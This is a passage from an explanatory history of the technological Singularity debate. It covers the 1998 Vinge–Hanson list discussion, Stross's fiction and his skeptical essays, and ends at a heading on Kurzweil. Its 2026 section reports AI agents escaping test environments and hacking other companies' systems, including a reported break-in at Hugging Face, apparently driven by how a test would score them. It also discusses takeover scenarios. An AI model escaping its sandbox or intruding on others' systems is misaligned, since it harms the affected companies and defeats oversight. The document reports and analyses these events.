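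More's comparison with cognitive scientists is weaker than it looks. People who had built a human-level program could change one part and run it again, or make a thousand copies of the best version, and scientists can do neither with a colleague's brain. Their failure to improve brains is therefore poor evidence about how hard it would be to improve programs, though this doesn't prove that the next step would be quick. Vinge did not make this reply. He remarked that most people found human-level machines harder to believe in than the step beyond them, and he devoted his answer to a scenario in which even human-level machines never arrive.

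### Whether faster thinking means faster progress

Hanson reduced Vinge's case for suddenness to one claim: "Smarter entities reproduce even smarter entities faster." He wrote that some people imagine an engineer whose task is to make herself 1 per cent smarter. If the first improvement takes her a year and the task never gets harder, the next takes 1/1.01 of a year, the one after that 1/1.01² of a year, and so on. These times add up to 101 years, by which point she has made infinitely many improvements and her intelligence is infinite.

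Hanson rejected the assumption that the task never gets harder, because people tend to make the easiest improvements first. If each improvement is 1 per cent harder than the last, the extra difficulty cancels her extra ability, so every step takes a year and she improves by 1 per cent a year indefinitely. If each is 2 per cent harder, every step takes longer than the one before. A runaway therefore requires ability to grow faster than difficulty, and nobody in the debate could measure either.

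Hanson gave several cases where difficulty had kept up with ability. Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable concepts first, and the return on further schooling eventually falls. Average IQ scores rose a lot over the twentieth century, but the rise was steady and did not accelerate. Computers had been making engineers more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, the regular doubling of components on a chip. Hanson wrote that "while engineers got smarter, their design tasks got harder". These cases show that a feedback loop need not produce accelerating growth. However, they all involve human brains with outside help, so they are less informative about what would happen if engineers could redesign the mind itself.

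Hanson's argument from economics rested on the difference between the level of output and its rate of growth. If people can do certain calculations faster, some kinds of production become cheaper and world output jumps once, but this does not make output grow faster afterwards. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year might suddenly become 10 per cent larger and then go on growing at 3 per cent. Hanson accepted that larger economies may grow faster, but this effect would have operated for thousands of years, so the historical trend already includes it. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) estimated from such trends that the world economy might switch to a much faster mode of growth in roughly another century and a half.

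Vinge defended a fast transition by telling Bostrom that computers can run simulations faster than brains can, just as human thought outpaces natural selection. He concluded that the next speed-up should look vertical compared with the human phase.

Hanson objected on the list that this only rephrased a paragraph of the 1993 essay. He read it as a claim that progress speeds up as the processors driving it get faster. He countered that progress had accelerated greatly over the last hundred thousand years while the speed of brains stayed the same, and that computers had become vastly faster over the last century without much increase in the rate of progress.

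The programmer Hal Finney defended Vinge. In *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), he suggested that computers might matter only above some threshold. Their total power was still small compared with that of all human brains, but it would be larger within a few decades, and later millions of times larger. Hanson answered that even if total computing power governed growth and kept increasing at its present rate, the economy would double perhaps every two years. He wasn't sure this was fast enough to be what Vinge meant. It is certainly slower than doubling every month or two, but it would make the economy 32 times larger after a decade, which would be an extraordinary change.

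Hanson had the better of this exchange, because Vinge never said how much progress speeds up for a given gain in processing speed, and he needed to in order to get from faster simulation to a transition within months. Hanson's historical evidence doesn't show that speed is irrelevant, though. Brains of constant speed may have achieved more once they had language, writing and trade, and faster brains might have achieved more still.

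Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager, had offered a calculation of this kind. In a passage that Hanson quoted to the list, Yudkowsky imagined computers as capable as people taking over the design of faster computers. They take two years to double their speed. The next doubling also takes them two years of thought, but they now think twice as fast, so only one year passes outside. The one after that takes six months. The series adds up to four years, at which point computing power is infinite.

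Hanson objected that the doubling time of hardware had not tracked the number of people working on it, and that nobody would expect to halve it next year by hiring twice as many researchers. This evidence is indirect, because a crowd of researchers has to coordinate, unlike a single faster researcher. Damien Sullivan, another commenter, pointed out that the feedback had already begun, since engineers use today's chips to design tomorrow's. Sullivan could see why this led to exponential growth but not why the growth should become explosive. Yudkowsky then said that the calculation was an illustration of positive feedback, not a plausible scenario. The calculation left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought, all of which he expected to speed things up.

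### Whether the rest of the world could keep up

More also doubted that a superintelligence, once it existed, would change the world suddenly, and expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". It would need money, the cooperation of people and companies, and physical work that takes time. More wrote that a sudden transformation "comes more easily to a computer scientist than to an economist". He noted that businesses had used computers for decades but had only recently begun to see apparent productivity gains, after reorganising themselves around the machines. He thought a handful of superintelligences would hardly alter overall growth, because they would mostly have to work at the pace of slower organisations.

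More made an exception for a world that already had advanced robots and nanotechnology, by which he and Bostrom meant machines that can build almost anything molecule by molecule. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence should be able to develop nanotechnology quickly. Even without it, he argued, important features of the world could change radically in a very short time, especially if we count thoughts and experiences as important. For example, minds might do a century's thinking while factories looked the same. He and Vinge agreed that nanotechnology without superintelligence would not bring about a Singularity, because people would find it too hard to design the complicated things it could make.

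More's obstacles make a transition of a day or two look very unlikely if it has to include the physical world. They count less against a transition of a few years, since a superintelligence could use that time to earn money, win allies and order equipment. His productivity example may also be misleading, because it is about people slowly learning to use a new tool. Vinge replied by referring to his earlier argument about simulation, which covers how fast minds can test ideas but not how long it takes to build anything. He added that a slow transition "would be ever so much safer" and that he hoped for one.

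The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford wrote, "Every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term", and argued that there always is one. If you push a swing in time with its motion, it goes higher without limit in a simple equation without friction, but the swings level off once you add a term for friction. Benford expected the Singularity to meet resistance from glitches, failures of power and support, and the resentment of everyone left behind. He thought most of humanity would take no part in it and barely notice it. The few who went "beyond view" would still depend on the rest for physical necessities and protection.

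Vinge agreed that nothing becomes infinite, and conceded to Peter McCluskey, who wanted to rename the idea "the transcendence", that the word "singularity" wrongly suggests otherwise. Benford's equation therefore refutes only a claim Vinge had not made. The point about supplies is stronger, because ordinary people would have some power over the transcendent minds at first. But that power would last only until those minds could supply themselves, and Vinge thought they would soon have their own infrastructure.

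Sandberg asked whether one small group could pull far ahead of everyone else. He thought it would be very hard, because advanced projects need specialists from many fields, and a group that hires them all is no longer small. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing technology indefinitely was somewhere between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy. He gave nuclear weapons as an example of a lead that did not bring dominance, since the United States had them first but could not stop other countries from building them. He expected superintelligence, too, to come after much earlier research, prototypes and competing projects. But his estimate assumes human specialists, and a machine that could learn every field and run as many copies of itself as its hardware allowed might not need the support of a nation.

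### Goldfish, insects and clocks

Vinge had told Wired magazine in 1995 that things would be "completely unknowable" after the Singularity. He said humans would understand posthumans about as well as goldfish understand us. The analogy assumes that minds can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, and that a mind cannot understand one far enough above it.

Hanson denied that comprehension works like this. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a vast range of claims, and restricted ones, which cannot. A goldfish fails to understand us mainly because it can't think abstractly. Humans can, so Hanson thought we could grasp the general nature of minds much more capable than ours, given enough knowledge about minds. The best accounts of those minds might need concepts nobody has yet, but he saw little reason to doubt that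 someone could explain them to us. Groups of people already understand things that no single member does. *Incomprehensible Minds*, a post to the list from earlier that summer, notes that older researchers on the mind complain of each generation reinventing the same concepts under new names. That would be odd if all the important concepts were still missing, unless minds like ours could never have them.

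Sullivan put the argument in terms of computers. A universal computer, given enough time and memory, can carry out any calculation that any other computer can, and humans seem able to act as universal computers. A more powerful mind would then differ from ours only as a new PC differs from an old one. A computer does differ in kind from a wristwatch, but Sullivan thought that believing in a similar gap between us and a higher mind was purely a matter of faith. A newborn superintelligence might find all our most advanced theorems obvious, but dogs probably find small numbers obvious too, and this doesn't make dogs profound.

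This argument establishes less than Sullivan wanted. A patient clerk with enough paper could work through a chess program by hand and make excellent moves without understanding any of them. An explanation that would take a person ten thousand years to follow is useless to them, even if every step is simple. Sullivan partly allowed for this, writing that beings who thought a thousand times faster than we do might "swamp us all". But he did not think this inevitable, and he expected that people who kept changing along with the technology could follow what was happening. He and Hanson did show that the goldfish is the wrong comparison, since it leaves out the ability that matters most.

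In his posts to the list, Finney asked whether even insects are as ignorant of us as the analogy suggests. He conceded that insects probably understand nothing in our sense, but argued that their instincts amount to a model of a world that includes humans. Butterflies treat large animals as a possible threat, which works reasonably well for escaping people with nets. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived by living alongside us. If we are like insects to posthumans, we might still predict the parts of their behaviour that are simple enough for us to describe, even if we could not begin to understand their thoughts.

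But insects got those instincts through many generations of natural selection, and humans would have had no such experience of posthumans. A butterfly that flees a net also cannot foresee that someone will plough up its meadow, which may matter far more to it. Finney's argument therefore makes total ignorance unlikely, but it doesn't show that we could predict what we would most need to know.

### Prediction without full understanding

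Bostrom thought it unfortunate that some people had included Unpredictability in the definition of the Singularity, because it "does tend to create a mental block". If nobody can know anything about the world afterwards, nobody can know which of today's actions would improve it, and there is no reason to try. This is a serious problem for Vinge, who had argued in 1993 that people could still choose the starting conditions, because that advice is no use if the outcome is completely unknowable.

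Bostrom himself expected a superintelligence to begin colonising space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were several competing agents, we could predict some of their behaviour by assuming they were economically rational. He also suggested that a superintelligence would keep the basic values its creators gave it, so we might work out roughly where the future would end up by learning those values. We might still be unable to imagine what it was like to live there. Posthumans could be as far beyond us in that sense as we are beyond goldfish, even if much of their behaviour was predictable.

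Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing, questioned whether superintelligent machines would take over. "Feynman never ran for President", he wrote, and very intelligent machines might have no wish to run other people's lives. They might also want different resources than we do. Humans and bacteria could each be called the dominant species on Earth, depending on what one means by dominant. Vinge liked this example and agreed that superhumans and humans might share a planet. He suggested that a superintelligence might most want to be on the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster, but that second- and third-rate superhumans might then be left on Earth with us.

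Even if machines did take over, Nielsen thought it "ridiculous" to say that we could make no useful predictions. You can predict something without being certain of it, as long as you have grounds for thinking some outcomes more likely than others. Before the 1996 American election, nobody knew for certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very probable.

Physics and mathematics also rule out some outcomes. Anyone who could signal faster than light could send messages into their own past, so it is very likely that no machine will ever signal that fast. In 1982 two groups proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. They used only facts physicists had known since the 1920s, so even familiar theories may contain limits nobody has noticed. Nielsen's example from computer science is Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of finding the output of an enormous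 logic circuit from a short description of it. Computer scientists have proved that no ordinary or quantum computer can solve it efficiently, however intelligent its programmer.

Vinge recalled having once suggested, much as a character in *Marooned in Realtime* does, that any clear and measurable goal would be within reach after the Singularity. He conceded that Nielsen had given good examples of clear goals that nobody could reach. But Nielsen admitted that his limits were "arguably not so interesting", and he was not sure anyone could say much about social, political or economic institutions. We can use the ban on faster-than-light travel to calculate how quickly posthumans could reach another star, but not to predict whether they would keep any humans alive.

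### Vinge's partial retreat

Vinge wrote that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong version of unknowability, but for some years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. On that view, the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no greater than a human mind. People are conscious of only a small part of what goes on in their heads, and a superhuman might be like a person with extraordinarily good intuition, whose decisions drew on vast amounts of information that never reached awareness. People could imagine such a creature by extending what they know about themselves.

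Vinge stood by the milder claim that progress in a superhuman world would be less knowable than past progress. Hanson was mostly satisfied, writing that it was hard to object much to "qualitatively less understandable" and that the central issue was now timing. Most thoughtful people would admit that our descendants might become very hard to imagine over a billion years, but Vinge thought this likely within a few years of the first superhuman AI.

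On the list, Mike Lorrey went further than Moravec had in 1982. He called the Singularity a horizon that nobody ever reaches, because people see further ahead as they advance. Vinge agreed that "horizon" was the better word for someone who became greater than human. He kept "singularity" partly because a horizon suggests that the same person goes on travelling towards it. In *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, he wrote that you could call a child an enhanced embryo, but the change is so large that the description seems wrong. This is a better argument for a profound change than the goldfish comparison. It depends on how much of the original person survives, not on whether anyone can understand the result.

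Vinge also appended a short 1996 essay to his replies as an example of what an unknowable world might be like. He wanted an alternative to the fear that posthumans would treat us as we have treated animals. He imagined a worldwide network of billions of minds, many of them superhuman, that competed the way bacteria and companies do, merging and splitting like the minds in the 1993 essay. Bacteria pass genes between very different types, so the losers in one contest can contribute to later solutions. Companies merge, split up and change size, and a failed company's knowledge often survives elsewhere. Vinge thought such a world would be frightening but need not be cruel. Sullivan replied on the list that Western markets already work much like this.

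Hanson had asked Vinge to rebuke fans who scolded other people for trying to analyse the posthuman world. Vinge didn't quite do so, but he said that he enjoyed such speculation himself and that in a soft takeoff it would be "a matter of life and death". This was far from his image of an opaque wall, but he did not give up the stronger language for good. In *Non-Singularity scenarios*, Brand summarised Vinge's 2007 talk as still predicting a transformation so profound that "the other side of it is unknowable".

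### Vinge's ranking and Hanson's complaint

On 15 September Vinge ranked the possibilities from most to least likely, while remarking that it would be "really foolish" to bet. In the post, which Hanson forwarded to the list, the order was:

1. A very hard takeoff from "fine-grained distribution", meaning a system spread over great numbers of small connected computers.
2. No Singularity, because people never get beyond ordinary software engineering and fail to manage complexity.
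3. Intelligence amplification, tied with "Metaman", a gradual merging of humanity and its machines into a single superorganism. The name comes from a book by Gregory Stock.

Vinge thus thought that a very sudden Singularity and no Singularity at all were each more likely than the gentle transition through Metaman. He gave no probabilities, so we can't tell how much more likely he thought one outcome was than another. He also didn't explain why he ranked a very hard takeoff as the most likely, after More and Hanson had argued mainly against one.

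Vinge did suggest how to tell whether the complexity of software would prevent a Singularity. If programmers went on specifying exactly what large systems should do, he would bet on failure. If they turned to less predictable, biological methods, and in ten or fifteen years people could best describe the most powerful systems in terms of animals, the Singularity was probably coming. Developers of the leading AI systems now train neural networks instead of writing out every rule, so this sign has broadly appeared. It counts against the failure he ranked second, but it doesn't show whether a takeoff would be hard or soft.

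The next day Hanson gave up. "O.K. Uncle", he wrote. He had tried to focus the discussion by sticking to one person's concept, on the assumption that the concept was specific enough to hold people's attention. Vinge now seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Vinge also had dramatic opinions about how soon this would happen and how fast things would change afterwards, but they were not part of the concept, and Hanson thought he was unwilling to elaborate on them or defend them. (Vinge had warned beforehand, according to Hanson (1998), in *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19*, that his work at the university might make his replies slow or brief.)

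Yudkowsky, who thought Vinge was right, had already conceded part of this. In a post on *Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that nobody could debate Vinge's statements without a specific model whose assumptions people could challenge. But he did not see why Vinge's opinions should matter so much, and told Hanson that he was asking about "*Earth's* Singularity", a fact about the world rather than Vinge's idea of it. Hanson asked why, if so many people agreed about a sudden Singularity, he could find no coherent, editorially reviewed analysis of it. That same day Yudkowsky gave his own reason for believing in one: "Because I, personally, think I can do it."

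Hanson's complaint is fair to the two-point version of the idea, which gives no speed and no way to measure how much less understandable the new kinds of progress would be. It is less fair to the 1993 essay, where Vinge put the posthuman era within a month or two of the first superhuman mind. His critics could dispute that timing, and did, but he still ranked a very hard takeoff first without answering their main objections.

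## Stross: a gradual Singularity in fiction, and doubt about a real one

Vinge's novel skips over the Singularity, but the characters in *Accelerando* (2005), by the British science-fiction writer Charles Stross, live through it and still can't agree on when it happened. In the fifth chapter, sixty-three people have travelled almost three light-years to a brown dwarf, an object too small to shine as a star. They are uploads, or software copies of human minds, and their ship is about the size of a drinks can. In a simulated Amsterdam bar, a journalist called Donna asks three of them whether they believe in the singularity and when it took place.

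Pierre says that it happened four years earlier, when the crew's minds started running on the ship. Su Ang puts it in the 2010s, when the father of Amber, the ship's queen, freed a group of uploaded lobsters. Boris says that it hasn't happened yet. Pierre then offers another date, 6 June 1969, when one computer sent the first packets to another on the network that became the internet. (On the real network this happened in late October.)

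Boris has the strictest definition. He requires the rate of change to become infinite in a moment, after which nobody from before can predict anything. This combines a finite-time singularity with a prediction horizon, and since nothing physical is likely to become infinite, a Singularity of this kind will probably never happen. Pierre dates the Singularity to 1969, using only the prediction horizon. He argues that nobody could have predicted today's world from what came before that date, but the same is true of many inventions. In a 2005 review, the blogger lethargic_man similarly suggested that the Singularity might date from the invention of writing or farming. A reader answered that unpredictability was necessary but not sufficient, and that change must also keep speeding up until people without augmentation can't keep pace. Another asked whether a stick and a clay tablet counted as augmentation.

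Su Ang chooses the date when the first minds, those of lobsters, moved from nerve tissue into a computer. Lobsters aren't superhuman, so her date doesn't meet Vinge's test. She means a fundamental change in the human condition, and her evidence is that the four of them are software having a drink. Pierre gives no reason for choosing the ship's launch, but that change happened to him then. Boris concedes a little, saying that the singularity is nonsense but uploading isn't. So he and Su Ang agree about what has happened and disagree only about whether to call it a singularity.

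Nobody in the bar proposes Vinge's criterion, the arrival of superhuman minds, although it would have settled the question. Earlier in the chapter, the narrator describes people in orbit around Jupiter whose mental extensions out-think their brains by many orders of magnitude. The narrator doesn't give a clear date, though. One passage shortly before the bar scene is set in "the last megasecond before the discontinuity", which would put the event less than twelve days away and make Boris right. Three chapters later, another passage is set a gigasecond, or about 32 years, after the singularity, and the narrator adds that nobody is sure when it happened, or whether it did.

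### Three parts and three generations

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Stross, Charles* calls *Accelerando* science fiction's fullest attempt yet to depict what a Singularity does to human life. Stross published it as nine magazine stories between 2001 and 2004, then arranged them in three parts called "Slow Takeoff", "Point of Inflexion" and "Singularity". Each part follows roughly one generation of the same unhappy family. Vinge classed the book as a soft takeoff, and a LessWrong post is titled *Accelerando as a slow reasonably nice takeoff story*.

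The first part follows Manfred Macx, who invents things in the early twenty-first century and gives the ideas away. Grateful companies supply his hotel rooms and flights, so he hardly needs money. His world is still recognisable, but researchers are uploading lobsters one neuron at a time, and the former divisions of Microsoft have automated their legal departments. The divisions create and swap subsidiaries so fast that tax demands arrive at companies that no longer exist. Manfred wants to dismantle the Moon and Mars and turn them into computers, which he calls a very long-term plan, meaning at least twenty or thirty years.

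His daughter Amber grows up to rule a small kingdom in orbit around Jupiter. By the fifth decade of the century, a single decade has brought more technological advances than all earlier history. Engineers replace the communications network in under a month. After cheap treatments for ageing ruin the insurance industry, a deflationary spiral wrecks much of the global stock market in just under fifty hours. The uploads on Amber's ship run at ordinary human speed and fall steadily further behind. On a straight-line projection, they will come home to as much change as the previous fifty thousand years brought.

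Nobody in *Accelerando* can name the day the Singularity began. The change is sudden in that growth is extremely fast, but it starts gradually. Stross keeps the family's concerns small enough to follow. Pierre spends much of the chapter avoiding Amber after a night that left him ashamed, and a lawyer has himself transmitted across three light-years to serve her with a lawsuit.

The last part centres on Sirhan, the son of the Amber who stayed at home (uploading copies a person, so there were two of her). He lives in a city hanging from a balloon in Saturn's atmosphere, because the inner solar system is no longer safe for people.

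### The posthuman economy

The planets are taken apart for material to build computers. By Amber's time, the solar system's computing power has stopped growing because nearly all the rock is out of reach inside planets and moons. Robots begin on Mercury, which slowly shrinks, and others start on the moons and asteroids. The material is made into shells of tiny computers around the Sun, each shell running on the waste heat of the next one in. This structure is called a Matrioshka brain, after the nested Russian dolls. Half-built, it already blocks so much sunlight that plants on Earth are dying.

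The minds living in these shells trade under a system called Economics 2.0. Ordinary money reduces every exchange to a price. Stross imagines replacing it with detailed models of what each party wants and how each would experience the result. Unaltered humans can't follow such a deal, let alone negotiate one. They can join by having their minds rebuilt, but this removes most of what made them human. Those who refuse own less and less of the solar system, and the other owners plan to use what remains.

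The humans call these minds the Vile Offspring. Some of their forerunners appear in Amber's chapters, where the narrator lists human/corporation half-breeds and "slyly self-aware financial instruments" among the beings nobody from an earlier century would recognise as human. The Vile Offspring don't seem to hate people, and to them Earth is a convenient supply of material. They also recreate dead humans from historical records, and many of these bewildered people arrive on Saturn as refugees. The population of the solar system is six billion or sixty billion, depending on whether one counts the copies and the simulated dead.

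Amber campaigns to get everyone out, and the lobsters, whom her father once helped, provide the means to leave. The survivors end up scattered between the stars. In the last chapter, Sirhan lives in a diamond cylinder fifty kilometres long, more than ten light-years from what remains of Earth.

Earth is therefore gone for good, and so is humanity's place as the leading kind of mind. No human group could take back the solar system, let alone rebuild the planets. But much of ordinary life continues. People still marry, bring up children and quarrel with their mothers. The uploads on the ship don't need to breathe or eat, but they find it disturbing to stop breathing and enjoy eating too much to give it up. Even death has become partly reversible. Before the discontinuity, some Mormons are already using genetic and family records to try to resurrect their ancestors.

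The posthuman order may not be permanent either. Amber's crew travel through an alien communications network and find another Matrioshka brain whose builders have vanished, leaving scavengers and swindlers in charge. A similar end to the posthuman order would be a collapse from within, the kind of failure against which Vinge later argued for keeping ordinary humans as a backup. Such a collapse would not bring Earth back.

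The critic Steven Shaviro reads *Accelerando* as a story about capitalism in "The Singularity Is Here", a chapter of the essay collection *Red Planets* (2009). On this reading, the Vile Offspring represent a financial system that already operates beyond anyone's understanding or control, so the Singularity is more a description of the present than a forecast. Much in the book supports this. The automated subsidiaries of the first chapter are an early version of the beings that later take Earth apart, and Manfred's practice of giving things away does nothing to stop them. The reading also explains why the takeoff is so gradual, since no machine has to wake up suddenly if companies simply automate a little more each year. But today's companies still need customers and staff, while the Vile Offspring need neither, which is why people in the novel become refugees.

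### A sudden Singularity from outside

Stross had already written about a much more abrupt event in *Singularity Sky* (2003). A travelling civilisation called the Festival enters orbit around a colony whose rulers have banned advanced technology. Telephones fall from the sky, and anyone who picks one up can ask for almost anything in exchange for a story or other information. Soon people own machines that make goods without human labour, and prices, wages and police authority collapse together.

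*Too Close to the Blowtorch of Progress* (Appell, 2025) quotes a passage calling this a "hard take-off singularity" that tore up social systems and economies. The narrator defines a singularity as a historical cusp where the rate of change "goes exponential, rapidly tending toward infinity". Exponential growth is still finite at any given date, so the narrator has confused two of the meanings that Sandberg separated.

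The colony's revolution is sudden because somebody else did the research long ago and delivers the results by telephone. Max More's objection that research and reorganisation take time therefore doesn't apply. The event is also local, since life on other planets continues much as before. The colonists' experience resembles that of foragers when farmers arrive in their valley, although here the newcomers leave after a while.

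The same novel has an even faster takeoff in its backstory. In the twenty-first century a superintelligence called the Eschaton emerges from Earth's computer networks and scatters most of humanity across distant planets, apparently overnight. Together the two books depict takeoffs lasting decades, weeks and almost no time, so it is hard to tell from the fiction which, if any, Stross expected.

### Stross's view in 2001

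In February 2001, a few months before the first *Accelerando* story appeared, the novelist Steve Stirling complained online that the Singularity was a thinly disguised version of the Rapture, the moment when some Christians expect believers to rise into heaven. He added that real growth curves level off in an S shape. Stross replied that this was "true and false in the same sentence", and reposted it to the Extropians list as *Re: The non-existence of posthumans*.

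Stross agreed that many believers made the same mistake as people awaiting the Rapture, and that each technology follows an S-curve. But he argued that new technologies keep building on old ones, and that enough stacked S-curves look very like an exponential. If intelligence is a kind of computation, he said, and people build a machine as intelligent as themselves, that machine can invent another one, and more hardware will make it think faster. Vinge called this weak superhumanity. It would solve many hard problems very quickly, but Stross considered the result rapid incremental improvement, not yet a singularity.

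That would require higher kinds of intelligence to exist, and Stross called this assumption "the big leap of faith". He said there was no evidence either way, and that if such minds did exist, we would understand them about as well as the cat on his mouse mat understood his post.

Stross also mentioned an experiment in which researchers had connected simulated neurons to real ones from a spiny lobster. He called it the first actual case of uploading, though only of a couple of neurons. He took the idea seriously in the post but didn't say how likely he thought it was. Ten years later he said it was unlikely.

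### Three arguments against the singularity

By June 2011, Stross was tired of emails from readers who took *Accelerando* for a statement of faith. That month, Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) reported on his essay *Three arguments against the singularity*, which the programmers' site CodeProject reposted. The essay sums up his view as "Santa Claus doesn't exist." He granted that he couldn't prove there would be no hard takeoff and could only guess how likely one was.

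On artificial intelligence, Stross argued that Vinge's route to superhuman minds requires human-equivalent ones first, and that nobody is likely to build those. Human intelligence arose from human bodies and survived because it helped primates to reproduce, so much of what comes with it is of no use to a machine or to the people paying for one. They want a computer that understands speech and takes hints, without sleep, laziness or motives of its own. Stross, for example, did not want a self-driving car that argued about where to go.

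Stross also saw an ethical obstacle to building conscious AI. Switching off a conscious program might be murder, and governments might restrict the research as they restrict work on human embryos. To get around this, the novelist Karl Schroeder had suggested centring an AI's sense of self on the person it serves, so that it experiences that person's needs as its own. Stross used the idea in his novel *Rule 34*. He thought such a machine might harm its owner by accident, but was extremely unlikely to try to make itself superintelligent.

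Stross thought uploading was possible in principle, but he predicted a "holy war to end holy wars" before it became common. If a copied mind works, either it has no soul or its soul is stuck in a computer, and he expected many religious people to find both ideas intolerable. He also doubted that uploads would thrive. He quoted Moravec's comparison of a human mind in a world of software to a deep-sea diver plodding among acrobatic dolphins, under constant economic pressure to shed the suit. Human minds evolved in bodies and natural surroundings, and Stross suspected that simulating the bodies and surroundings would be harder than copying the mind.

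Stross also criticised Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, which holds that if advanced civilisations survive and run many detailed simulations of their ancestors, most people with experiences like ours are simulated, so we probably are too. Stross wondered why anyone so advanced would bother with ancestors as primitive as us. He thought the idea would make a good framework for a high-tech religion, but objected that nobody inside a simulation could disprove it. These objections address the wider set of beliefs that Singularity enthusiasts often share, so someone could accept them and still expect a superintelligence next year.

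Stross predicted that there would be no hard takeoff, no slow takeoff, and no other exponential outburst driven by AI. He expected increasingly attentive machines with the intelligence of "the serving hand rather than the commanding brain", which would bring disaster only if people had self-destructive impulses. He concluded that it was unwise to live as though any of the three ideas would come true in his lifetime.

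### Replies to the essay

Robin Hanson published "The Betterness Explosion" the same day, and Stross added a link to it. It is a parody in which someone discovers a theory of betterness, uses it to become better at everything, including theories of betterness, and soon takes over the world. Hanson's point was that "intelligence" may be a name for many separate abilities, with no single insight that improves them all. In *Stross on Singularity*, Hanson called the link an honour. Both men doubted a sudden explosion, but Hanson had long expected uploads to transform the economy, because a copy of a skilled worker could do that worker's job. Employers already pay billions of people who sleep, get bored and have motives of their own, which counts against Stross's claim that nobody would pay for a human-like mind.

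One reader of the essay, signing as Simon, distrusted any argument that "nobody will want to build an X", especially when X sounds really cool. He said he could name half a dozen people who would build a self-regarding AI tomorrow, whatever the consequences, and that he was one of them. This is a good reply, because a ban on human-like AI, or a general lack of interest in it, would prevent it only if it held for everyone able to build it.

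Another commenter pointed out that Stross had discussed only AI based on a human template, and had left open whether self-improving AI was possible in general. The commenter suspected that it would be very hard to build because there was no model to work from, and Stross agreed. He added that the brain might be too finely adapted to running "a shaved plains ape" to be easy to tweak, and that even a successful copy would probably behave like a baby for its first months.

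Someone else suggested that uploads running much faster than real time could cause rapid change without any new kind of AI, as long as hardware kept improving. Stross doubted that it would, because chip features had already shrunk to about 20 nanometres and he expected heat and cost to become obstacles once manufacturers had to stack circuits in layers.

The novelist Ramez Naam supported Stross in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, a post first published on Stross's blog. Naam argued that very little work on strong AI was going on, for lack of incentives, and that a hard takeoff would be unlikely even if somebody succeeded.

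Stross followed the essay with another that traced these hopes to Nikolai Fyodorov, a nineteenth-century Russian thinker who wanted humanity to resurrect all its dead and settle in space. In a LessWrong thread about it, readers discussed other critics' similar charge that belief in the Singularity is a matter of faith. One reader replied that if the critics thought the belief was false, they should just argue that. The history may explain why the idea appeals to people, but it doesn't show that the idea is false, since people also told myths about flying long before anyone built an aeroplane.

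### Stross since 2023

Stross's later comments are mostly about the effect of believing in a Singularity. *We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus* (Werdmuller, 2023) quotes a November 2023 talk in which Stross apologised, as a science-fiction writer, for his part in the rise of Silicon Valley's oligarchs. The Torment Nexus is an internet joke about a company that proudly builds the invention a novel had warned against. Willison (2023) reproduced a passage in which Stross complained that rich men had read dystopian novels and "mistook a dystopia for a road map", although the novelists were only entertainers.

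*THOUGHT FOR THE DAY*, a social-media post under the name cstross, says that the singularity "has been cancelled" and replaced by the "spamularity", a flood of text from programs good at seeming intelligent to gullible people. About twenty years after *Accelerando*, Stross told the news agency AFP, in an interview carried by Black Belt News Network, that he was thinking about a story with a different premise: "What if there is not a singularity but everybody believes in it?" Its characters would have to live with half-baked versions of the promised technologies.

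According to an extract in *August 2026 AI links*, Stross still saw no reason to think that language models are sentient. He called them word-association mechanisms, with no body and no way to connect their words to things in the world. He argued that humans evolved to look for intentions behind events, so when we read fluent text we imagine a mind that isn't there.

### The serving hand in 2026

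Stross was right about what customers would want. The AI agents of 2026, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, take instructions in ordinary language and can often work out what a vague request means. Developers didn't have to give them bodies or primate needs. But these agents also undermine the argument behind his prediction, which was that superhuman AI was unlikely because it would have to come by way of a human-like mind. Developers instead trained programs on enormous amounts of text, and the programs reached human-level performance on many tasks without anyone settling whether they are conscious. One of Stross's commenters had already observed that half the tasks thought to require consciousness no longer seemed to.

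Incentives turned out differently from what Stross and Naam expected. In *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Finn (2026) describes companies putting trillions of dollars into research that could sideline humanity.

The forecast that machines would be obedient has had a mixed record. Finn also lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that escaped their test environments and hacked into other companies' systems. In the largest of these incidents, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that about 700 agents had taken part ("Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..."). Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test would score them.

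The economist Brad DeLong, in the same collection of links, denies that there was any mind behind the break-in. He describes millions of blind shoves at machine speed, one of which happened to open a door. Stross could accept that description, which fits his view of language models well. But it doesn't make his forecast right, because he had treated a lack of will as a reason to expect little danger beyond accidents. These agents did something nobody had asked for, and they didn't need to want power, or anything else in the human sense, to do it. They were also still pursuing a task that people had set them, so they were hardly the commanding brain either.

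Of Stross's arguments, the comparison with a hand and a motorcycle has held up least well. Stross assumed that a machine would become superintelligent only if it wanted to, but its owners may want it to. The writer Alberto Romero, in another linked piece, says that OpenAI and Anthropic are betting everything on using coding agents to automate AI research. Romero thinks that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind regards this as at best a detour. The bet may fail, but if it succeeds, machines following instructions would bring about the kind of AI-driven takeoff that Stross thought unlikely in 2011.

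## Kurzweil and the growth models: can a smooth curve be a Singularity?

In the talk where Vinge classed *Accelerando* as a soft takeoff, he did the same with Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), a nonfiction forecast. Kurzweil is an inventor known for machines that recognise text and speech. He expects a change as deep as the one Stross imagined, but thinks it will follow a smooth curve that people can plot decades in advance. "Singularity" is an odd name for such a change, because on this view it has no definite starting date.

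### The law of accelerating returns

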